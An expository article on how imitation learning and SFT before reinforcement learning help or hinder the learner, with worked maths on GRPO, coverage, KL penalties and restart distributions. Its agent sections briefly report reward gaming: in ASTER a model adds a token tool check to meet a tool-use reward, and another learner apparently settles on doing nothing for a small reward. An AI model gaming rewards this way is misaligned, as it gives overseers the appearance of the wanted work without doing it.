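# How imitation before reinforcement learning helps or traps the learner

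## How imitation is followed by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Starting from scratch can be very slow, because a program that acts at random may never do anything that gets a reward. Engineers therefore often start with imitation. The program copies recorded examples of good behaviour, called demonstrations, until it performs passably, and then tries to improve on them by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned in this order, starting from the games of strong human players, and so do many language models that work on mathematics and coding problems.

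A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability for each action in each situation. For a Go program, the situation is the board and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The *imitation start* is the policy produced by copying, and the *handoff* is the point where copying stops and reinforcement learning begins. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game or an answer, sampled from the current policy.

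### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took there. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to maximise the sum over all pairs of

log πθ(a | s),

the log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action. The logarithm makes neglect expensive: raising an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 gains exactly as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

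Suppose an expert met the same junction ten times, went left eight times and right twice, and never went straight on. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 maximize the likelihood of those choices. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical study of cloning followed by reinforcement learning, adds a smoothing term, which changes each probability to (times the expert took the action + 1) / (visits + number of actions). That gives 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The smoothing matters during reinforcement learning because the learner never tries an action with probability zero, so it cannot find out whether that action is any good. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, but they can give an action such a low probability that the learner is very unlikely to try it.

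Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a language model that has already had general training on text. The demonstrations are worked answers to prompts, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw the same parallel in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* and note that both methods depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. SFT uses no reward, so it trains the model to reproduce a mistake in a worked answer just as much as the step that solved the problem.

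### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning aims at a different quantity, the average reward of the policy's own rollouts, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a rollout and R(τ) its reward. To improve J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. At first sight that takes a sum over every possible rollout, which is hopeless. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and this identity turns the impossible sum into an average over rollouts that the policy produces itself:

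∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σt ∇ log πθ(at | st) ].

The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The result is the *policy gradient* method, which samples rollouts, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each action taken in proportion to the reward that followed.

Raw reward is a clumsy weight. If every rollout scores between 90 and 100, every sampled action gets a large push upwards, the bad ones included, and only the small differences carry information. The usual remedy is to subtract what the policy earns on average from the same situation. The result is the *advantage*,

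A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the average return from s under the current policy and Q is the average return when the first action is a. Better than usual means a push up, worse than usual a push down. Subtracting V leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to one and a push common to all actions cancels. It does cut the noise.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts cloning (SFT) and reinforcement learning into one formula, in which both average ∇ log π over examples, weighted by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the examples come from a fixed dataset, while in reinforcement learning the coefficient depends on reward and the examples come from the current policy. Imitation therefore affects reinforcement learning through the examples, because the policy that generates them starts out as the one imitation produced. In the simplest case, the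 policy has one adjustable score per action, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. The average update to an action's score is its probability times its advantage. If two actions have the same advantage but one has probability 0.1 and the other 0.001, the first gets an average update a hundred times larger.

### One group of eight answers

Estimating V usually takes a second neural network about as large as the first. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, avoids the second network by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and using their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight.

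Suppose the prompt is a mathematics question, a checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. (This divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does.) Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the two correct answers and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a muddled line in a correct solution is made more likely along with the rest. GRPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favors, the token is pushed no further until the policy draws fresh samples.

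If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. When all eight answers are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *NGRPO* (2025) describes this problem and notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In groups of eight attempts, the results would be uniform (all right or all wrong), and so useless to GRPO, about 43%, 23% and 96% of the time, respectively. *RePO* (2025) points out that a policy also produces uniform groups more often when its answers have grown alike.

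### Entropy, coverage, pass@k and the KL penalty

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the possible actions, and is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Four equally likely actions give 2 bits, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.24 bits, and a policy that always makes the same choice has zero entropy. Entropy does not depend on whether the choices are correct, so a policy with zero entropy may always be right, and one that chooses evenly among four answers may always be wrong.

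*Coverage* is how much probability a policy gives to the good answers that later training needs to sample. Suppose two policies trained by imitation both put 0.9 on the same wrong answer. If the first gives the correct answer 0.05, it will produce it about once in 20 samples. If the second gives it 0.0001, it will produce it about once in 10,000. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as the share of answers drawn from a good policy π to which π gives at least N times the probability that the learner does. A lower share means better coverage. For example, if π gives three answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the learner gives them 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, only the third gets less probability from the learner than from π, by a factor of 200. The share is therefore 0.2 at N = 100 and zero at N = 1,000. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that good coverage is both necessary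 and sufficient for a method that draws N answers and keeps the best to succeed. They say the link is less well understood for GRPO.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, pass@20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. The true probability is unknown in practice, so evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With 50 correct out of 200, pass@10 is 0.948. Using 0.25 in the simpler formula gives 0.944, a small example of the bias that led the Codex team to use the longer one. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the samples must be independent draws from the model. The result also depends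 on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choices are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

The *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy. It equals a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y) / πref(y)), and training maximises reward minus this penalty. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so in the two-stage recipe it is the model trained by imitation. If the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy has moved to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence (in natural logarithms) is 0.51. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.02. If the reference had given the second answer a probability of one in a million,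 the penalty for moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would be 0.25. If it had given that answer zero probability, the penalty would be infinite, so the penalised policy could never produce it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

So a strong KL penalty can itself keep a learner close to its demonstrators, but not every training run has one. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) observes that many GRPO implementations set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round, so the reference changes as the learner does.

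### Three things that go by the name of imitation

The oldest approach uses records of people performing a task, such as playing Go or controlling a robot arm. The policy often starts with random weights, and nearly everything it does when reinforcement learning begins comes from those records.

Pretraining a language model on a vast body of mostly human text is also imitation, because the model learns to predict the next token that a writer produced. The text contains good solutions, bad ones and much that has nothing to do with solving problems, so it is not a set of expert demonstrations of any one task. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues analyse pretraining and SFT under a single formal objective, with caveats, but the two are more alike in their mathematics than in their data.

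The third kind is SFT on worked answers. The word "demonstration" can mislead here, because a model now often writes the answers. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes a common recipe in which a very large reasoning model writes solutions and a smaller model, of perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters, learns to reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues reviewed application studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they relied increasingly on data generated by open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

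How much a model learns from worked answers depends partly on who wrote them. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2-2B on competition mathematics. Its best test accuracy was 17% with human-written solutions and 23% with solutions from a larger Gemma model. Even machine-written solutions that ended in a wrong answer improved it more than correct human ones. Their main explanation is that the machine-written text was closer to what the small model would have written itself, and the human solutions did work better after a language model paraphrased them. The strength of the writer is evidently not the only factor. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, on answers from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through reinforcement learning, and on mixtures of the two. The copy's answers transferred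 better to reasoning outside mathematics than the larger model's did, and a mixture with 70% from the copy did best. Both results concern accuracy straight after SFT, so they don't settle how good a starting point such a model is for reinforcement learning.

A finding about one kind of imitation therefore may not apply to the others. Even "without imitation" can mean different things. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random play, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model, skipped SFT but started from a network pretrained on human text.

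### What counts as helping and what counts as trapping

Researchers disagree about how imitation affects the reinforcement learning that follows it. Some argue that it lets the learner find reward at all and puts it in situations worth practising. Others argue that it removes options the learner would have needed, entrenches human habits and copied mistakes, and may even leave a network less able to adapt. The same hundred thousand demonstrations can have both effects, which is part of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

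Starting with imitation *helps* if reinforcement learning then reaches a given level of performance sooner, or ends at a higher level, than it would from a stated alternative. It *traps* the learner if performance ends lower after the same amount of training. The alternative could be random weights, a pretrained model without SFT, a shorter period of imitation, or different demonstrations, so it has to be stated. These definitions follow measures that Taylor and Stone (2009) describe in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, which addresses the broader question of whether learning one task speeds up learning another. They distinguish initial performance, the time needed to reach a threshold, and final performance, and warn that a method may do better on some measures and worse on others.

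In an invented example, a learner trained first by imitation solves 40% of problems when reinforcement learning begins, 60% after 1,000 updates and 62% after 5,000. A learner without imitation solves 2%, 45% and 70% at the same points. Imitation helped the first learner reach 60% sooner but also trapped it, since it finished eight points lower. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 updates would have seen only the benefit.

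Comparing learners at equal effort also requires deciding whether to count the first stage. Taylor and Stone distinguish comparisons that ignore the earlier training from those that count it, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls these "weak" and "strong" transfer. If the copying in the example took as much effort as 2,000 updates, the fair comparison is between the imitation learner after 3,000 further updates and its rival after 5,000, and the early lead may vanish. It is also hard to tell when a run has ended. Learning curves can stay flat for a long time and then rise, so a learner that finishes lower at a fixed budget may be slow rather than stuck.

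## How demonstrations help a learner find reward

A learning curve can stay flat for thousands of updates because the learner hardly ever does anything that earns more than usual. Imitation avoids this delay by raising the probability of demonstrated actions, whether or not the learner would ever have tried them on its own. On this view, demonstrations only have to make success frequent enough for the learner to improve from reward, even if imitation alone doesn't make it good at the task.

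In the simplest case the length of the wait can be calculated exactly, and it is startlingly long.

### The wait for a rare action

Suppose a softmax policy with one adjustable score per action chooses between two actions, and the better one earns d more reward on average. Write p for the probability of the better action. Its advantage is d(1 − p), so exact gradient ascent raises its score at the rate d·p(1 − p). The other action's score falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2d·p(1 − p). Under a softmax, a small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore

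dp/dt = 2d·p²(1 − p)².

Time t here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so at a learning rate of 0.1 ten updates make one unit. When p is small the right-hand side is roughly 2d·p². One factor of p is there because the policy rarely takes the action. The other comes from the softmax, in which the same rise in score adds less probability to an action that has little to begin with. Integrating from a starting probability p0 up to one half gives

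T = (1/2d) · [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)],

which is close to 1/(2·d·p0) for small p0. With d = 0.1, the better action needs about 540 units to reach one half if it starts at 0.01, and about 50,000 if it starts at 0.0001.

The learner spends nearly all of that time at tiny probabilities. The climb from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes about 25,000 units, half of the total, and the climb from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes 99% of it. During the climb to 0.01, the average reward rises by only about 0.001, so anyone watching the curve would think nothing was happening.

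Behaviour cloning on demonstrations of the better action follows the gradient of log p. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by p, so the gap between the scores widens at 2(1 − p), which stays close to 2 when the action is rare. In the same units, cloning raises the action's probability to one half in 2.8 units from a start of 0.01 and in 5.1 from a start of 0.0001. Cloning can also stop much earlier and still help. About 2.3 units raise p from 0.0001 to 0.01. The policy still chooses wrongly 99 times in 100, but the reinforcement learning that follows takes about a hundredth of the time it would have taken from 0.0001.

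The example understates the difficulty of reinforcement learning by using exact gradients, which don't depend on which actions the learner happens to try. A real learner at p = 0.0001 needs 10,000 attempts, on average, to try the better action once. But the example also uses two isolated scores, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across situations, so progress on easy problems can raise the probability of good actions on hard ones.

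### When all eight answers score the same

With GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, the same difficulty leads to wasted groups, in which every answer gets the same score. If each answer is correct with probability p, the answers in a group of eight are all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This probability is one half when p is 0.083 and about 85% when p is 0.02. When p is 0.0001, only one group in about 1,250 contains a correct answer.

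Larger groups help. Half the groups of size G are uniform when the success rate is about 0.69/G, so increasing the group size from 8 to 64 lowers this halfway point from 0.083 to 0.011, but each group then needs eight times as many answers. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes speeds up learning only by a constant factor. When successes are rare, the share of groups that contain one is proportional to the success rate p, and each such group pushes the score by about the same amount. The average push is therefore still proportional to p, and the wait still grows as 1/p0.

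If a modest amount of SFT lifts the success rate on a prompt from 0.02 to 0.2, the share of groups that produce an update rises from 15% to 83%. The argument applies most strongly when the reward is pass or fail, because a reward that gives partial credit can score eight failed answers differently, so the learner has something to follow before its first success.

### Vanishing gradients, before GRPO

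The problem is older than GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt must be small whenever the model's own answers to it earn nearly the same reward. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward over those answers, the length of the gradient is at most

6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound. A model whose answers are all mediocre is as stuck as one whose answers are all terrible.

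The gradient can be even smaller than this upper limit. In the two-action example, it shrinks in proportion to σ², much faster than σ^(2/3). Razin and colleagues also compared training times for a simplified linear model. Reinforcement learning needs time at least on the order of 1/σ², while SFT needs only on the order of log(1/σ), the same contrast as 50,000 units against five.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which were small models even then, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model earned low rewards that barely varied, often because it continued the text it was given instead of doing the task. On one of the three, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101, compared with 0.537 when SFT came first. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or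 an entropy bonus did not improve on 0.101. After an SFT stage with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual optimization steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full SFT stage.

Two results support the vanishing-gradient explanation. First, reinforcement learning was slow even when the learner didn't have to sample good answers by luck. The team built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained networks on one set of labels and then rewarded a label that the set had left out. Reinforcement learning still progressed slowly, while SFT reached the maximum reward quickly. Second, reinforcement learning added to the gains from SFT. On the story questions, the improvement made during reinforcement learning was roughly 5 to 18 times larger after SFT than without it.

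I would not assume the count of three in seven holds for current models, because they are far less likely to ignore an instruction and continue the text instead. The inequality still applies to them on any prompts they nearly always fail.

### What coverage buys

The two-action example has a single right answer with a given starting probability. Coverage theory deals with the same question for a whole distribution of good answers, and also with where their probability comes from.

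In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues trace a learner's coverage, or how readily it samples correct answers, to its training data. Suppose 10% of the answers in the data are correct, and the learner produces 1% of the data's answers at least 100 times less often than they appear there. In the worst case, all of that 1% is correct, so a tenth of the correct answers have become hard to sample. Drawing about 1,000 answers and keeping the best would then fall short by roughly 10%. Because imitation passes on the coverage of its demonstrations, there is no reason to expect good coverage of a task that the demonstrations don't include.

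It passes that coverage on cheaply, which is the more surprising half of the theory. A learner's overall mismatch with its data, measured by KL divergence, tends to grow with the length of the answers, because small errors at each token add up. For one simple family of models, Chen and colleagues show that the divergence can be as large as H/(4n), with H the number of tokens and n the number of examples, whatever method fits the model. Coverage ignores the small errors and counts only the answers that the learner has made far too rare. Their guarantees for it avoid this dependence on length, and in a graph-reasoning experiment coverage ended up equally good for short and long sequences while the divergence grew. A learner can therefore be a poor copy of its demonstrators and still produce their good answers often enough to sample. (Longer copying is not always safer. In the same experiments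 coverage sometimes got worse as training went on, a loss that a later section takes up.)

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines whether a cleverer exploration method could work without coverage. It compares the starting model with the best policy, meaning the one with the highest reward minus the KL penalty. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the best policy's probability to the starting model's. If the best policy gives an answer probability 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.0001, C is at least 5,000. Roughly, C is the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a good one.

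Methods that only sample from the current policy and reinforce what scores well may need on the order of C reward checks. Methods that deliberately seek out informative answers can use far fewer, and the number need not depend on C at all. This matters when a check means paying an expert or running a slow proof checker. But the model may still have to generate many answers. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw on the order of C samples from the model, up to a ceiling of exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.04, the ceiling is about 72 billion, which is too high to help much.

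The theorem covers a simplified class of policies, a softmax over fixed features, and learners that reach answers only by sampling from the model. It does not cover GRPO on a transformer. Under further assumptions, practitioners can avoid the theorem's limit by using a learner that explores step by step, which needs the model to cover each step rather than the whole solution. If a solution has twenty steps and the model gets each right with probability one half, it produces the whole solution about once in a million attempts, yet no single step is hard to find. Starting the learner from states along a demonstration relies on the same arithmetic.

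### Useful habits in wrong solutions

An experiment with a number puzzle suggests that "success", which so far has meant a correct answer, needs a broader definition. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used identical reinforcement learning to train two language models of about the same size on this puzzle. Both started with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

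Starting accuracy can't explain that difference. Gandhi and colleagues propose that it arose because Qwen already had useful habits, such as checking intermediate results and abandoning failing approaches, which Llama seldom did. To test this, they gave Llama a small amount of SFT on solutions that showed these habits, written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. They then repeated the SFT using only solutions that showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer, and Llama did just as well.

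The wrong solutions can help because each rollout is a search, and they show the learner how to search. A worked answer that shows how to try a combination, check whether it overshoots and try another is useful even if it never reaches the target, because the same procedure will succeed on some other puzzle. The reward then strengthens the procedure, but it doesn't strengthen every habit. After SFT on all the habits together, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking and reduced the use of subgoals and working backwards from the target.

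Two controls make the result more convincing. Longer answers alone did not help, since Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an empty chain of thought or with placeholder tokens of matching length. Extra mathematics alone was not enough either. The researchers took documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and had a model rewrite them all as question, thought and answer. Llama caught up with Qwen after further training on documents rich in the habits, but improved much less after training on documents with few of them, even though the format and the amount of text were the same.

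This still fits the theory of coverage if coverage includes ways of working as well as final answers. A policy may sometimes get the right answer by a poor strategy while giving a good strategy almost no probability. However, the experiment tested only two small models on one puzzle, and 250 steps is a short run. Llama without SFT might have improved with more training.

### Agents that fail without SFT

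Much of the recent evidence comes from agents, language models that work over several turns and call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Reward is likely to be hard to find in their tasks, because success can require several valid tool calls as well as sensible use of the results. If a task needs five calls and the model writes a valid call with probability 0.3, all five are valid with probability 0.0024. If SFT raises 0.3 to 0.95, that probability rises to 0.77.

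In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use the least powerful tool that would do the job, for example a calendar reader instead of a tool with access to an entire workspace. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with eight rollouts per prompt. Without SFT, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and stayed there. After SFT on 1,994 example interactions, it climbed steadily to near its maximum. They suspect that the original model struggled to write valid calls and to keep a multi-turn interaction coherent. The collapse could also be explained by their reward rule, under which a rollout loses a full point for calling a powerful tool too soon but earns 0.1, less small deductions, for doing nothing useful and nothing forbidden. A policy that had learned to do nothing would also score close to zero, so the learner may have found this small reward and settled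 on it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues' *ACLArena* (2026) offers a more informative comparison, because it starts from the same model on both search and mathematics. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B-Base on search tasks, fewer of its outputs had a valid format and more ran past the length limit. On mathematics, reinforcement learning without SFT raised the model's score from 6.5% to 25.8% on AIME 2026, a competition for school students. The pretrained model could already do some mathematics, but it had not learned the structured tool calls that search required. The mathematics training also raised its score on a search benchmark from 13.3 to 22.0 before any search training, a kind of spillover that the two-action example leaves out.

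For the same reason, skipping demonstrations does less harm on tasks that can be solved without tools. *Deep But Reliable*, a 2025 study of agents that inspect images, found that a model trained without SFT did reasonably well on benchmarks where many questions need no tool, but poorly on those where it had to inspect images closely over several turns.

SFT alone also did worse than SFT combined with reinforcement learning. In *Deep But Reliable* (2025), a model trained only with SFT beat one trained only with reinforcement learning on most datasets, but models trained with both scored far higher than the SFT-only model. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a three-billion-parameter model that checks its own reading of an image. On the benchmark CVBench, it scored 75.3% with reinforcement learning alone, 77.9% with SFT alone and 83.8% with both. On CountBench,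 which tests counting, the three scores were 72.0%, 72.4% and 74.9%, so the order was the same but the gaps were smaller.

Not every agent benefits from SFT before reinforcement learning. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) describes an agent that searches code repositories with a single tool. SFT improved its performance at first, but direct reinforcement learning produced a better agent in the end. The model may already have used the tool often enough to find reward, in which case SFT would have had little to add and could still have narrowed what the agent tried.

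### Demonstrations, or only the format?

If these agents fail because they cannot write a valid tool call, they may not need demonstrations of the task. An engineer could put an example call in the prompt, add a small reward for valid syntax, or restrict the model's output to well-formed calls. Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. In their account, SFT mainly teaches the model the interface and format, and reinforcement learning supplies most of its competence.

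*Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026) describes a model that looks for unusual events in video and has a tool that returns extra frames from a chosen stretch. Under direct reinforcement learning, training collapsed and the model rarely called the tool. When it did, it could not work the new frames into its reasoning and often fell back on a generic description of the video. A decoder that guaranteed syntactically valid calls would not have fixed this failure to use the frames.

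Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, tested the question more directly on competition mathematics with a code interpreter, starting each time from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Without SFT, and with a reward for correct answers, the model drifted towards using the interpreter as little as possible. They then gave the reward only if the answer was correct and the model had used the tool. Tool use rose at first, but often shrank to a quick check after the model had already reasoned in words, which met the tool requirement without making the tool part of the reasoning.

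Demonstrations did not always fix this. Two existing SFT datasets, in which most solutions made only one or two tool calls, gave final results no better than skipping SFT. Zhang and colleagues then divided their own 45,000 demonstrations by the number of calls. The 4,000 with at least nine calls led to the highest accuracy after reinforcement learning, ahead of the full set, and the 22,000 with at most one call led to the lowest. All the demonstrations had run without tool errors, so the sets differed in how their solutions used the tool. However, the smaller set also meant fewer SFT updates if the number of passes stayed the same, so some of the benefit may have come from lighter training.

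Their results also show that demonstrations can help without first making success more frequent. The original model, reasoning without tools, scored 72.7% on AIME 2025. It scored 54.6% after SFT on the tool-heavy demonstrations, then 85.0% after reinforcement learning. Correct answers were already common before SFT, which made them less frequent but increased repeated use of the interpreter. The model had seldom sustained such use when trained with reward alone.

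## How demonstrations change the situations a learner practises in

In the two-action example, the learner faced the same single choice on every attempt. Most tasks are longer, and the choice that decides the reward may come late, in a situation the learner seldom reaches. The learner gets no feedback on situations it never enters, so copying even mediocre actions can help if they lead it to situations where its choices affect the reward.

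### Twenty steps to one reward

In a task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, suppose one action leads to the next step and the other ends the attempt. The learner earns a reward only if it completes all 20 steps. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) studies this task at various lengths under the name "blind cliff walk". A learner that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. A clone trained to imitate demonstrations that chooses correctly 95% of the time at each step succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts.

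Suppose a learner has never seen which actions are right, but its trainer can choose where it starts. The trainer first puts it one step from the goal, where a random choice succeeds half the time, so it finds the right action in two attempts on average. The trainer then moves the start back one step. The learner already knows how to finish from there, so it has only one new action to find, which takes another two attempts on average. Over 20 steps, that makes about 40 attempts. Attempts get longer as the start moves back, so the total number of actions grows with the square of the task's length instead of exponentially.

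The backward learner is given better starting states, while the clone has better actions, which also lead it to better states. The clone reaches the final choice in 38% of its attempts, whereas random play reaches it once in 524,288. If reinforcement learning then goes well, the success could have come from the actions the clone inherited or from the practice it got near the end of the task. To find out which, an experimenter has to supply the states without the actions.

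### Visited states and the states that matter

The policy gradient can be written as a sum over states,

∇J ∝ Σs d(s) Σa Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s),

where d(s) is the share of its time that the current policy spends in state s. A state that takes up a millionth of the policy's time contributes with a weight of one millionth, however much better the policy could do there. This multiplies the difficulty of rare actions, since the learner must first reach the state and then try the action.

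*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives two examples of learners that rarely visit the states they need to learn from. In the first, a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, a learner acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. The second example has only two states. As the policy learned to stay in one, it visited the other less, and the share of time it spent there fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷. The average reward stayed almost flat for a very long time because further improvement depended on the state the policy had nearly stopped visiting.

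Their remedy is a *restart distribution*, μ, a set of probabilities from which the trainer draws the learner's starting states. Suppose training continues until better actions could add no more than ε, on average, in the states the learner visits from those starts. Kakade and Langford proved that its shortfall from the best policy, measured from the task's normal start, is then at most

ε / (1 − γ)² · maxs [ d*(s) / μ(s) ].

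Here γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards, and d*(s) is the share of time an optimal policy spends in s. The last factor measures *mismatch* and is large if the optimal policy often visits a state where the learner rarely starts. A tighter version of the bound replaces μ with the learner's actual visits.

In the 20-step task, ignoring discounting, a perfect policy spends one twentieth of its time at each step. Random play spends about a millionth of its time at the last step, so the perfect policy visits that step about 52,000 times as often as random play, but only 1.7 times as often as the clone. Averaged over the states that random play visits, taking the right action once and then continuing at random raises the chance of reward by only about 0.00001. Based on the learner's own experience, the possible improvement would therefore appear to be almost zero, even though the best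 policy succeeds every time.

The bound is a worst case, and the best policy that a network of limited capacity can represent for the chosen starts may be a poor one from the normal start. Still, the bound supports Kakade and Langford's practical advice to use whatever is known about where an optimal policy goes and start the learner there. Spreading the starts evenly over every reachable state would be infeasible or extremely wasteful in many problems, as Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) point out in *Behavioral Exploration*. Demonstrations narrow the choice, since even a clumsy demonstrator who finishes the task has been through states that lead to the reward.

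### Starting partway through a demonstration

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded a single 15-minute demonstration that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind the game to correct mistakes. Their agent practised from states saved in the recording and was not trained to copy the moves. At first it started near the end, and the start moved earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point on. After two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and exploited a reappearing key that its trainers had not known about.

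Since the training gave the agent no credit for resembling the demonstrator, the benefit came from the starting states. But the average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on the games Gravitar and Pitfall, where the team found no settings that let the agent get through the full sequence of starts. Training took too many resources to repeat the runs, so nobody knows how reliably the method works, even on Montezuma's Revenge.

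Salimans and Chen report that moving the starting point backwards in order was crucial, and the 20-step task suggests why. Suppose the trainer instead picks one of the 20 starting points at random for every attempt, and the learner keeps the actions from any attempt that succeeds. The learner then needs about 240 attempts instead of 40, which is still far fewer than a million. But the number of attempts grows with the square of the number of steps when starts are random, and only in proportion to it when they are ordered. At 2,000 steps, random starts need about 500 times as many attempts, and the gap would be wider for a 15-minute game, which has more steps.

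*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) gives the example of a learner practising a backflip. If it always starts from a standing pose, it has to master the early phases first. Starting from states in a demonstration lets it practise the later phases sooner, so it can learn faster. This requires a simulator that can reset the learner to any saved state. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by having an existing policy, the guide, act for the first part of each attempt before the learner takes over. As the learner improves, the guide hands over earlier, until the learner does the whole task alone.

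The accompanying theory assumes that the guide visits the states an optimal policy would visit, within some factor C, but not that it acts well in them. Under that assumption, the number of samples needed by even a simple learner that explores through occasional random actions grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas it can grow exponentially without a guide.

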